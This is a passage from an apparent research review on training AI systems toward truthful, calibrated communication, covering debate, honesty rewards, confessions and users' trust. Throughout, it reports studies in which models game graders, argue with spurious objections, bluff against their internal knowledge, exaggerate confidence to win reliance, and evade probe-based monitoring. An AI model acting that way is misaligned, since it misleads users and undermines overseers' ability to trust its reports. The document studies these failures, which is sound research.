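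The drawback is that correct but unstable arguments also lose, and many long proofs depend on every step. The proof also allows the estimator's computation to grow by a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 128 for two subclaims but about 11 billion for ten. The honest prover's guaranteed advantage can also be tiny. When ρ is 4 and the argument is five levels deep, the advantage is 1/4,096 on a scale where the final round is worth up to 1. Three of the authors found an error in the original main theorem, and the July 2026 version corrects it by changing the definition of stability.

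Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small language models with this method in *When Debate Fails*. The prover's behaviour hardly changed, and the estimator's accuracy did not steadily improve. Their models failed to learn even the ordinary task, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the method would stop more capable models from obfuscating.

### What people believe after a debate

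Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer the researchers assign it. The judge can question the consultant but hears no opponent. Consultancy is a stand-in for ordinary RLHF, though a harsh one, because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 121 claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. The participants were 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics, chosen from 650 candidates. They judged each claim true or false before and after three rounds of argument from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had scientific sources to cite. The table shows how often they were right.

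| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The paper's summary gives the improvement from debate as 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, but these figures are the gaps between the final scores after debate and after consultancy. Debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The gap is wider for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. The gap for sceptics could be due to chance.

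Judges who heard only one side mostly accepted its answer. The consultant changed the minds of 75% of judges when it argued for the right answer and they had started with the wrong one, and 51% of judges who started with the right answer gave it up when the consultant argued against it. A persuasive adviser is therefore useful only if something else makes it honest. Among mainstream judges, debate cut the share of sessions in which the judge switched from a right answer to a wrong one from 22.9% to 8.6%.

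The participants also rated their confidence, which Rahman and colleagues scored with the Brier rule. The average loss was 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Debate helped participants choose the right answer, but they remained overconfident. They were right 70% of the time after debate, and if they had stated 70% confidence in every answer, their loss would have been 0.21.

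In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. They chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, an increase that chance would rarely produce. Accuracy in the consultancy group was effectively unchanged, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

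The difference between these groups is less certain than it first appears. The debate group started well below the 50% that guessing would give, so it had more mistakes to correct. The final scores differ by about nine points, and the percentages imply only 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. By a standard calculation, chance could easily produce a gap of this size between such small groups. But debate did better in both experiments, and together they are reasonable evidence that people form more accurate beliefs after hearing two opposed systems than after hearing one that may be wrong.

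Carro and colleagues also found that people's judgements after a debate were more often correct when they were more confident. Of all the judgements they pooled, 61.3% were correct, compared with 75.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A developer could train on only these more confident judgements, but that would discard nearly three quarters of the total, and a quarter of those kept would still be wrong.

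### Juries

Another way to improve the verdicts is to collect several and take a vote. If three judges are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

A majority vote of three independent judges is right 65% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only 35% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Voting therefore helps only if debate has made the typical judge right more than half the time, and it lowers accuracy on questions where most judges share a misconception.

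Carro and colleagues took judgements they had already collected from human judges and grouped them into small juries. The accuracy of the majority vote rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% after them. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The researchers also had some participants discuss the question with one another after the debate, but accuracy stayed at about 62 to 63%.

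Juries of AI models did not benefit significantly from debate and voting, and juries of seven did no better than juries of three. Discussion did help when the seven judges were different models, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong answer only 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong answer 27.8% of the time. Copies of a model probably make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

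### When debate helps an AI judge

Reinforcement learning needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so most would have to come from AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes conflicting early results with such judges. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debaters who quote a hidden text give the judge new evidence, which is easier than helping it reason better about evidence it already has.

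Carro and colleagues' results with AI judges were also mixed. When the judges weren't told what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Elasky and colleagues tried to find out what makes the difference. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known solutions. The stronger model in each pair proposed an answer, and another copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. The weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the proposer, which could defend its own answer, a fairer baseline than a consultant told to defend a false one. The researchers gave equal weight to right and wrong answers when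 scoring the judges, so a judge couldn't do well by accepting everything.

Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no difference for the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was on its own. These judges also tested the critic's objections themselves, and did their own checking in at least 90% of the correct post-debate verdicts that the researchers reviewed. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of checking it. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but in only 16 to 31% with one.

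The experiment can't show whether either condition alone would be enough, because it tested only five pairs, and in each pair the conditions either both held or both failed. The successful pairs were also the most capable. Elasky and colleagues' June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics problems and describes the requirement as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

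Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the rebuttals, the judges in the successful pairs reached the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time. This supports asking a competent second model to check an answer, but it is weaker support for the original theory, in which debaters need many exchanges to narrow a dispute down to something the judge can settle.

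### Training on the verdict

These experiments used debate to judge answers without training the debaters on the verdicts. Training them is a harder test of debate, because they may discover a judge's weaknesses as they practise against it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first work to show the result in its title.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the human rater. One copy of the model, Alice, wrote a solution, and another, Bob, criticized it. The judge, a weaker model, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the remaining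 share. The baseline had no Bob, so the judge read only Alice's solution. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She had learned to write solutions that convinced the judge without being correct. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed close to its peak. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. A model trained directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered

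(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

of the gap. This percentage describes an improvement of about two points, and the figure for training on the right answers comes from a single run. The more useful result is that accuracy lasted. On a question without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy begins to fall and so can't stop training at the right moment.

The researchers also had to limit the critic's statements to between 50 and 150 words, because in early trials Bob won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. They think that debaters will exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions, even though a limit can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters on easier mathematics problems the same year. In that study, too, the solutions became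 more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge became less reliable.

Bob's reward helps explain this behaviour. He receives 1 − r whether or not Alice is right, so he never gains by admitting that a solution is correct. Kenton and colleagues told him to confirm correct solutions, and he often did early in training, but rarely by the end. The same pressure also pushed Alice towards correct answers. When the researchers told her to give wrong ones, she learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because correct solutions were easier to defend.

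In a separate test, they used the right answers to reward Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever verdict that was. This reward depends on the accuracy of the reader's beliefs, with an AI judge as the reader. Bob learned slowly, although he could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones himself. The judge may have been too inconsistent for him to learn what worked, or it may have changed its verdict too rarely.

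All of this took place in mathematics, where the judge's preferences don't affect whether a solution is correct. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling persuasive arguments from sound ones on subjective questions. They also measured only the accuracy of the solutions, so the experiment doesn't show what a person would believe after reading a solution without a critic.

### Beliefs outside the verdict

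*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) defines the error of a debate as the difference between its outcome and the true answer. By this measure, a debate that reaches the right verdict has no error, even if the judge has also come to believe something false along the way.

A verdict also carries less information than a credence. In the example of the cold supplement, the user began 70% sure that it worked, and the evidence supported 20%. If the user judged a debate on the question, the debater arguing against the supplement would win whether the user ended up at 45%, 20% or 0%, although the user's expected Brier loss would be 0.22, 0.16 or 0.20 respectively. The other debater has a reason to correct an exaggeration only if doing so might change the verdict.

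The winning side might also tell the user, falsely, that the supplement damages the kidneys. An opponent limited to a hundred words may have a better use for them than defending the supplement's safety. The user would then give the right verdict about colds but leave with a new false belief about kidneys. If both debaters take a false assumption for granted, neither gains by correcting it.

Carro and colleagues came closest to measuring such effects. They had one group read a debate on one question and then answer a different question about the same topic. For example, someone might read about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the benefit carried over,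 because people who answered the question they had read about reached a similar accuracy, 57.6%. But that comparison is imprecise, and the people who answered a different question could really be anywhere from 13 points less accurate to 15 points more accurate. The two questions also depended on the same general belief, in this case whether supersonic airliners had ever existed, so the test could not detect a false belief about something else that a judge had picked up from the debate.

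## Honesty training: rewarding what the system says

In a debate, the reward depends only on the verdict. A developer who wants every claim to be sound can instead reward the statements themselves, but must first decide what makes a statement acceptable.

### Truthfulness, honesty and truth-seeking

A developer might want a system to be truth-seeking as well as truthful (saying what is true) and honest (saying what it believes). *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes truth-seeking as the ability to question one's own beliefs and correct them by reasoning. The chatbot of 1543, trained on church texts, is honest when it denies that the earth goes round the sun. A truth-seeking chatbot would reason that astronomical observations are better evidence than the Pope's announcements, and ask how well the new theory predicts future observations. Honesty training would not correct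 the first chatbot's mistake. Truthfulness training probably wouldn't either, because the people checking its answers in 1543 would have marked the correct one wrong.

Truth-seeking is hard to reward because it can fail in many ways. The post lists seven, including confirmation bias, repeating conventional wisdom and writing too vaguely to be proved wrong. When the researchers trained models on one measure and tested them on another, the second score stayed the same or got worse about half the time. Their test for vagueness resembled a belief-accuracy reward with a surrogate reader, because it scored an answer by how much it helped another model predict what a web search would find. The test failed because which answers counted as useful depended on the model making the predictions, and the scores did not correlate with the models' general quality.

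Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness to honesty as a standard partly because anyone can compare a statement with the evidence. To show that a person lied, a court has to establish what they believed, and it is often unclear what a language model believes. A company could also satisfy an honesty standard by training its model to believe convenient falsehoods. They would therefore prohibit "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognized this. An invented drug dose would break the rule even if the system believed it, but an error that every textbook shares would not.

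### Checking a whole answer

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used this kind of check to train models. For each request, they collected web pages on the subject. A second model compared the answer with the most relevant passages and gave a reward of 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. The last column gives scores for general chat quality, as judged by another model.

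| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Chat quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Overall quality, rated by a model | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Score based on the share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All or nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The paper's introduction gives a larger improvement for long answers, from 76.2% to 45.8%, but this figure comes from biographies alone. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after), so the model was mostly leaving out wrong claims.

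Rewarding the share of supported claims worked less well because a model can raise that share by adding irrelevant facts or statements too general to be false. But the all-or-nothing reward gives "I don't know" the same reward as a correct answer, so a model with a 95% chance of being right earns 0.95 on average by answering and 1 by declining. Only the penalty for diverging from the original model encourages it to answer. When Chen and colleagues made this penalty too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers. The check also detects only contradictions, so a false claim passes if no retrieved passage covers its subject.

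### Paying for "I don't know"

A developer can avoid this by making a correct answer worth more than declining. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct, giving it earns 2p − 1 on average, so the model should answer when p is above a half. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, describe a more general rule, proposed by Kalai and colleagues, that charges t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The average reward for answering is then

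p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is above the confidence target t. For medical questions, a developer might set t at 0.9, so each wrong answer would lose 9 points. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that models can learn to follow a target stated this way.

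Wei and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions, with search results provided. On average, training only for correct answers produced 52.2% right and 47.7% wrong, while the reward that allowed for declining to answer produced 44.4% right and 18.8% wrong. Whether the second result is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

A model can also learn to decline everything. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained a small network to find its way through mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, 0 for an error and c for retreating to a safe square nearby. With standard methods and c at 0.3 or more, the network soon retreated every time. Early in training it was bad at mazes, so retreating paid better, and once it had stopped trying it had no successes from which to learn. The researchers' solution was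 to maximize

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log P(no error)

The first term falls without limit as success becomes less likely, so training keeps pushing the model to attempt the task. On competition mathematics, the most cautious language model gave wrong answers to 8.9% of problems, compared with 79.1% for a model given ordinary training, and solved only 3.1 percentage points fewer. It must therefore have declined at least 73% of the problems, and at least a third of the answers it gave must have been wrong.

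Stated confidence gives users more information than a choice between answering and declining. Damani and colleagues' reward, which combines correctness with the Brier score, also improved calibration on subjects outside the training data. Across six other sets of questions, calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training for correctness alone and 0.21 after training on the combined reward.

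Suppose the Brier score has weight k relative to the reward for correctness. If the model states its confidence accurately, an answer with probability p of being correct earns p − kp(1 − p) on average. With k at 2 and p at 0.3, that is −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model has the same incentive to answer wrongly as with the log score. Tan and colleagues prove that the Brier score removes this incentive only if k is at most 1. They also found that models trained on badly designed rewards sometimes answered wrongly on purpose.

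### When only one answer can be checked

Some true statements are much harder to verify than others. A failed test proves that a program has a bug, but passing tests don't prove that it has none. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what happens when a reward pays for a claim that it can't check. Suppose a model earns b for calling a program correct, with no proof required, and r for calling it buggy and giving an input on which it fails. If the program is buggy and the model finds such an input with probability p, the honest answer earns pr on average and the bluff always earns b. Honesty should survive training if

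pr/b > 1

With p at 0.7 and b at 1, for example, r has to be above about 1.43. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on logic puzzles, short programs and school mathematics. The model ended up bluffing nearly all the time in most training runs well below the threshold, but in none above it. Just below the threshold, some models recovered because they became better at proving the honest answer before they stopped trying. Raising r much further did harm. With pr/b at 3, two programming models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct.

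In one of the puzzle tasks, the researchers examined a model after its honesty had collapsed. A linear probe, a simple classifier they had fitted to the model's internal activity before training, could still identify the right answer. Rewarding the model's statements had therefore taught it to give answers that contradicted its internal representation of the problem.

### Rewards from internal activity

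If a model represents the truth internally even when its output is false, a developer could use that representation as the reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried this at the interpretability company Goodfire, in *Features as Rewards*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, check claims written by Google's smaller Gemma 3 12B, and trained probes to predict the verdicts from Gemma's internal activity. When a probe flagged a claim as probably false, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it, and other probes scored the result. Scoring with probes cost about a ninetieth as much as scoring with Gemini would have.

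The full system made false claims 58% less often than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from Gemma making fewer mistakes in the first place. Inserting corrections as Gemma wrote improved the text that followed, which accounted for 35 points, and the corrections themselves accounted for 13. Someone who used the trained model without the probes would get only the 10 points. The probes learned to reproduce Gemini's verdicts, so the method doesn't strictly reward honesty and may reward a false statement where Gemini is wrong.

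Training against a probe could teach a model to change its internal activity instead of its claims. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by running the reward probes on an unchanged copy of the original model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes experiments that used no separate copy and trained the model directly through the probe's score. The unwanted behaviour stayed rare, but the original probe became much worse at detecting it. Fitting a new probe restored detection, so the model still contained the information in a different form.

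### Confessions

Another approach rewards a model for reporting honestly on its own answer. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. Another model scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a task can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another by admitting it.

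Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that admitting a fault is usually easier than hiding it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a trick. Rewarding the answer encourages the trick. In the confession, denying the trick might also work half the time, but the model can point to the line where it cheated, which even a weak grader can verify.

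In one experiment, the model had to write sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words for a grader that was bad at counting. It learned to put false word counts after its sentences, and the grader's verdicts on the answers became less accurate. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those in which it behaved well. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of all cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its misbehaviour. OpenAI attributes most of these failures to genuine confusion, since a model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer questions about its faults honestly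 but leave out those nobody thought to ask about.

The confession also has to be about a particular answer. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that when researchers described a type of situation and asked models how they would behave, the models' predictions correlated at only 0.04 with what they did, and tended to understate harmful behaviour. A confession also corrects a user's false belief only if the user sees it, and OpenAI presents confessions mainly as a monitoring tool.

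### A stake in being relied on

Calibration training assumes that a model that can estimate its chance of being right will report that estimate. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) tests what happens when the model benefits from being trusted. In the game, a user can do a task herself or pay an AI agent to try it. The agent knows its chance of success and reports high or low confidence. It collects the fee whether or not it succeeds, but a failure may make the user less willing to hire it again.

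Complete honesty is provably not an equilibrium of a two-round version of this game. If the user believed every high report was honest, she would blame a failure on bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without hurting its reputation.

They then had a language model play the agent and told it its true probability of success, so it didn't have to estimate anything. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It also reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete, so it almost never made the opposite error.

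In a second test, the model answered real multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated its chances of being right. It was overconfident by about 10 percentage points when asked directly and by 19 points in the game. Its confidence also became less informative in the game, as the average difference between its confidence in right and wrong answers fell from 0.285 to 0.139. Arghal and colleagues calculate that, with the exaggeration seen in the first test, a user who believed the reports would lose 68% of what she could gain from an honest agent. Nearly three quarters of that loss would remain even if she knew exactly how often the agent exaggerated, because she could no longer tell from a high report which tasks are easy.

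The experiment used one model and simulated the user with a formula. The researchers also gave the model its stake by placing it in the game, so the results don't show that ordinary training creates such a motive. But companies earn more when people use their systems more, and a developer who trains on both accuracy and continued use would create a similar conflict. A proper scoring rule ensures accurate reports only if nothing else in the reward depends on what the system reports.

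### Where checking statements falls short

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask their models to do more than say true things. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to avoid almost all lies, including white lies, and not to create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. Claude should share relevant information by default, unless other considerations, such as danger to other people, outweigh this. It should influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI similarly tells its models not to mislead users by saying false things or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change users' understanding. The models should also let users reach their own conclusions and not steer them towards an agenda.

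In the cold supplement example, the reply that described one favourable trial and left out the larger ones would break both companies' rules, although every sentence in it was true. But to enforce these rules, a grader has to judge what impression a reply gives and what the user would want to know. That requires modelling a reader, which Evans and colleagues had hoped to avoid by judging statements alone.

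If a developer rewards only the truth of each statement, a system can still mislead people in other ways when it gains by doing so. *Truthfulness standards and credibility*, a reply to Evans and colleagues, lists implicit suggestion, emotional manipulation and falsehoods that fall just short of negligence. It argues that systems will often have an incentive to mislead, because most tasks will include situations where misleading the user improves performance. Checking for truthfulness can also create an incentive to deceive. *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, a 2023 paper that defines deception formally, includes experiments with language models that deceive in order to be evaluated as truthful.

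True statements can also fail to inform the reader. If a patient asks whether she can drink alcohol with a new medicine, and the system replies with an accurate paragraph about liver enzymes, every statement would pass a check for accuracy, but she may still not know whether she can have a glass of wine. Unlike a reward based on readers' forecasts, a reward for true statements gives the system no incentive to write something she can use.

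However, a statement reward does not encourage a system to exaggerate in order to overcome a user's doubts. In the supplement example, it would favour the accurate "20%" over the flat denial, even though the denial did more to correct the user's belief.

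## Paternalism: when exaggeration makes beliefs more accurate

A belief-accuracy reward depends on where the reader ends up, and sets no limit on what the system says to get them there. Suppose a user starts with credence b, the system states a probability m, and the user moves a fraction w of the way from b to m. If the evidence supports p, the user ends up at exactly p when the system states

m = b + (p − b)/w

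When a user starts at 50% and the evidence supports 70%, the best statement depends on w, which measures how far the user moves towards what the system says. If w is 1, the user adopts the system's figure, so it should say 70%. If the system honestly said 70% to a sceptical user who moves only halfway, the user would reach 60%, so the system does best by saying 90%. A user who overreacts, with w at 2, would reach 90% after hearing 70%, so the system does best by saying 60%. In the supplement example, the reward favoured the flat denial because the user similarly discounted unwelcome news.

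### Displaying more confidence than the adviser has

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this kind of exaggeration on people. Participants answered 32 two-choice questions on one of four tasks: dating a painting, recognizing an American city, spotting sarcasm in online comments, or guessing someone's income level from census data. They moved a slider to show their answer and how sure they were of it. A marker then showed the AI's advice on the same slider, and they could revise their response. The "AI" advice was the average response of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.074.

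People changed their response only about half the time. The researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would move the slider and another to predict how far. Together the two networks acted as a surrogate reader. The researchers then looked for a better way to display the AI's confidence. If A is the logarithm of the odds that the AI gives its preferred answer, the display shows

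displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(αA + β))

With α at 1 and β at 0, the displayed confidence is the AI's real confidence. Raising β raises the minimum confidence the display can show. With both at 1, for example, a real confidence of 60% appears as 80%. The formula never changes which answer the AI recommends. Vodrahalli and colleagues chose the α and β that gave the best log score for the user's predicted final response, which amounts to a belief-accuracy reward. The chosen β was large, so the display showed high confidence even when the AI only slightly preferred one answer.

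They then recruited 50 new Americans for each task and randomly showed them either the real or the altered confidence. Accuracy improved more with the altered display on nearly all the tasks. When they tried the same formula on people in the UK, final accuracy with the altered display was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities, or 5.2 points higher overall. In the American and British data combined, chance would rarely produce a difference this large.

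Some of this benefit may have come from correcting a mistake in the experiment. While collecting data for their surrogate reader, the researchers told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate. But it was right 90% of the time on paintings and 87.5% on cities, the two tasks used in the UK. People who gave the advice too little weight were partly responding to what they had been told, so an accurate figure might have helped them without any exaggeration.

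In another test with 100 people, one group saw the same high confidence beside every painting. Their final accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 82.7% for the group shown the fitted formula's confidence and 79.2% for the group shown the real confidence. With about 25 people in each group, these differences could be due to chance. But they suggest that the exaggeration worked mainly by getting people to follow an adviser more accurate than they were more often, and did little to show them when to follow it.

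Exaggeration did harm when the adviser was less reliable. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its advice raised their accuracy by 11.9 points when its average stated confidence was also 70%, but by only 7.2 points when it claimed 80% and 6.5 points when it claimed 60%. People accepted 41% of the wrong suggestions from the overconfident AI and 28% of those from the calibrated one. The two experiments differ in several ways, including the number of answers to choose from, but the adviser's accuracy is a likely reason for the opposite results, since pushing people to follow advice does little harm if the advice is right nine times in ten.

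Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their system can mislead users and say the method is not yet suitable for practical use. They also assume that users never adapt. Their participants had little chance to adapt, because nobody told them which answers were right.

### Users who learn to discount

An example with invented numbers shows what adaptation does. An assistant answers many yes-or-no questions. Its answer has a 75% chance of being right on half of them and a 99% chance on the other half. Users start at 50% and move halfway towards the probability it states. By the formula above, the ideal statements would be 100% for the first half and 148% for the second. The assistant can't state more than 100%, so it does best by claiming to be certain every time. The table gives the average expected Brier loss.

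| Users | Assistant states its real confidence | Assistant always says "certain" |
|---|---|---|
| New users, who move halfway | 0.137 | 0.128 |
| Users who have learned what "certain" means but still move halfway | 0.137 | 0.147 |
| Users who have learned to rely fully on the assistant's record | 0.099 | 0.113 |
| Users who take every statement literally | 0.099 | 0.130 |

Exaggeration helps at first. But the "certain" answers are right only 87% of the time, and users who notice this start treating "certain" as 87%. If they still move only halfway toward that figure, they end up at 68.5% on every question, and their beliefs are less accurate than if the assistant had been honest from the start. Exaggerating also destroys information, as it did when the AI agent exaggerated to be hired. Even users who know the assistant's record exactly can't tell a 75% answer from a 99% one. If the assistant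 went back to stating its real confidence, users might at first discount an honest "99%" as well.

People learn this faster when they find out the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a series of science and logic questions with an AI adviser that was instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the adviser 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so the adviser that had always been wrong was at least as persuasive. In the first experiment, participants who noticed that the adviser was unreliable couldn't tell whether it was mistaken or had been told to mislead them.

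A weather assistant's exaggerations would therefore soon stop working, while an assistant that answers questions about history or diet could exaggerate for years. But the developer also has the least evidence on those subjects that exaggeration brings people closer to the truth.

Users who discover exaggeration may also reject good advice. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and showed them the right answers during practice. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI recognized the miscalibration, compared with just over a quarter in the first experiment. But they lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before, and rejected more of its correct advice. Overall, knowing about the miscalibration did not help them.

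### Correcting trust without misstating confidence

A system can influence how much people rely on it without misrepresenting its confidence. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), people each made 30 decisions with an AI's help and rated their trust in it from 0 to 10 after each one. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

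The researchers had the AI give reasons for its answer when a person's trust in it was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Both changes made people's decisions more accurate. Showing the same explanations every time worked less well, perhaps because people stopped examining them.

Most of these experiments simulated the AI, but one used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the science questions. The model worked through each question ten times and gave its most common answer. When a user's trust was too low, they saw a supporting explanation taken from an attempt that reached that answer. When it was too high, they saw a counter-explanation taken from an attempt that reached the other answer. Both explanations were the model's actual reasoning, and the counter-explanation reflected real disagreement between its attempts. When the user and the model initially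 disagreed and trust was low or high, the user's final accuracy rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. At low trust, users rejected 44% of the model's correct answers, down from 65%, and at high trust they accepted 42% of its wrong answers, down from 56%.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tried a small deception. When people's trust was low, the screen showed "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds, although the AI was doing no extra reasoning. This did not help. A ten-second wait before deciding, with no false statement, did reduce reliance on wrong answers among people with high trust.

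The method depends on knowing how much each user trusts the system. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from users' earlier decisions and the AI's record, but could not reliably detect when it was low or high. A system would therefore have to ask users, which at least lets them know that it is taking their trust into account. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling them so explicitly. Their participants also learned the right answer after every decision, which many real users do not.

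### How far a conversation can move beliefs

Allowing a system to exaggerate is more dangerous if it can change people's minds easily. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory described it and their evidence to GPT-4 Turbo, which was told to persuade them that the theory was false. The conversation had three rounds and lasted about eight minutes. On a 100-point scale, belief fell 16.8 points more than in a control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, the effect had not faded two months later.

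Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that *Science* later issued an expression of concern about inconsistencies in the paper's data. Phelan, writing for the journal's publisher, mentions inconsistent screening of participants and a coding error that added extra rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 cover 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190 in the paper, and the average reduction is still about 20%.

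The chatbot seems to have achieved this without exaggerating much. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the claims examined as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false. So people with firm false beliefs will sometimes change their minds when they hear accurate, specific evidence.

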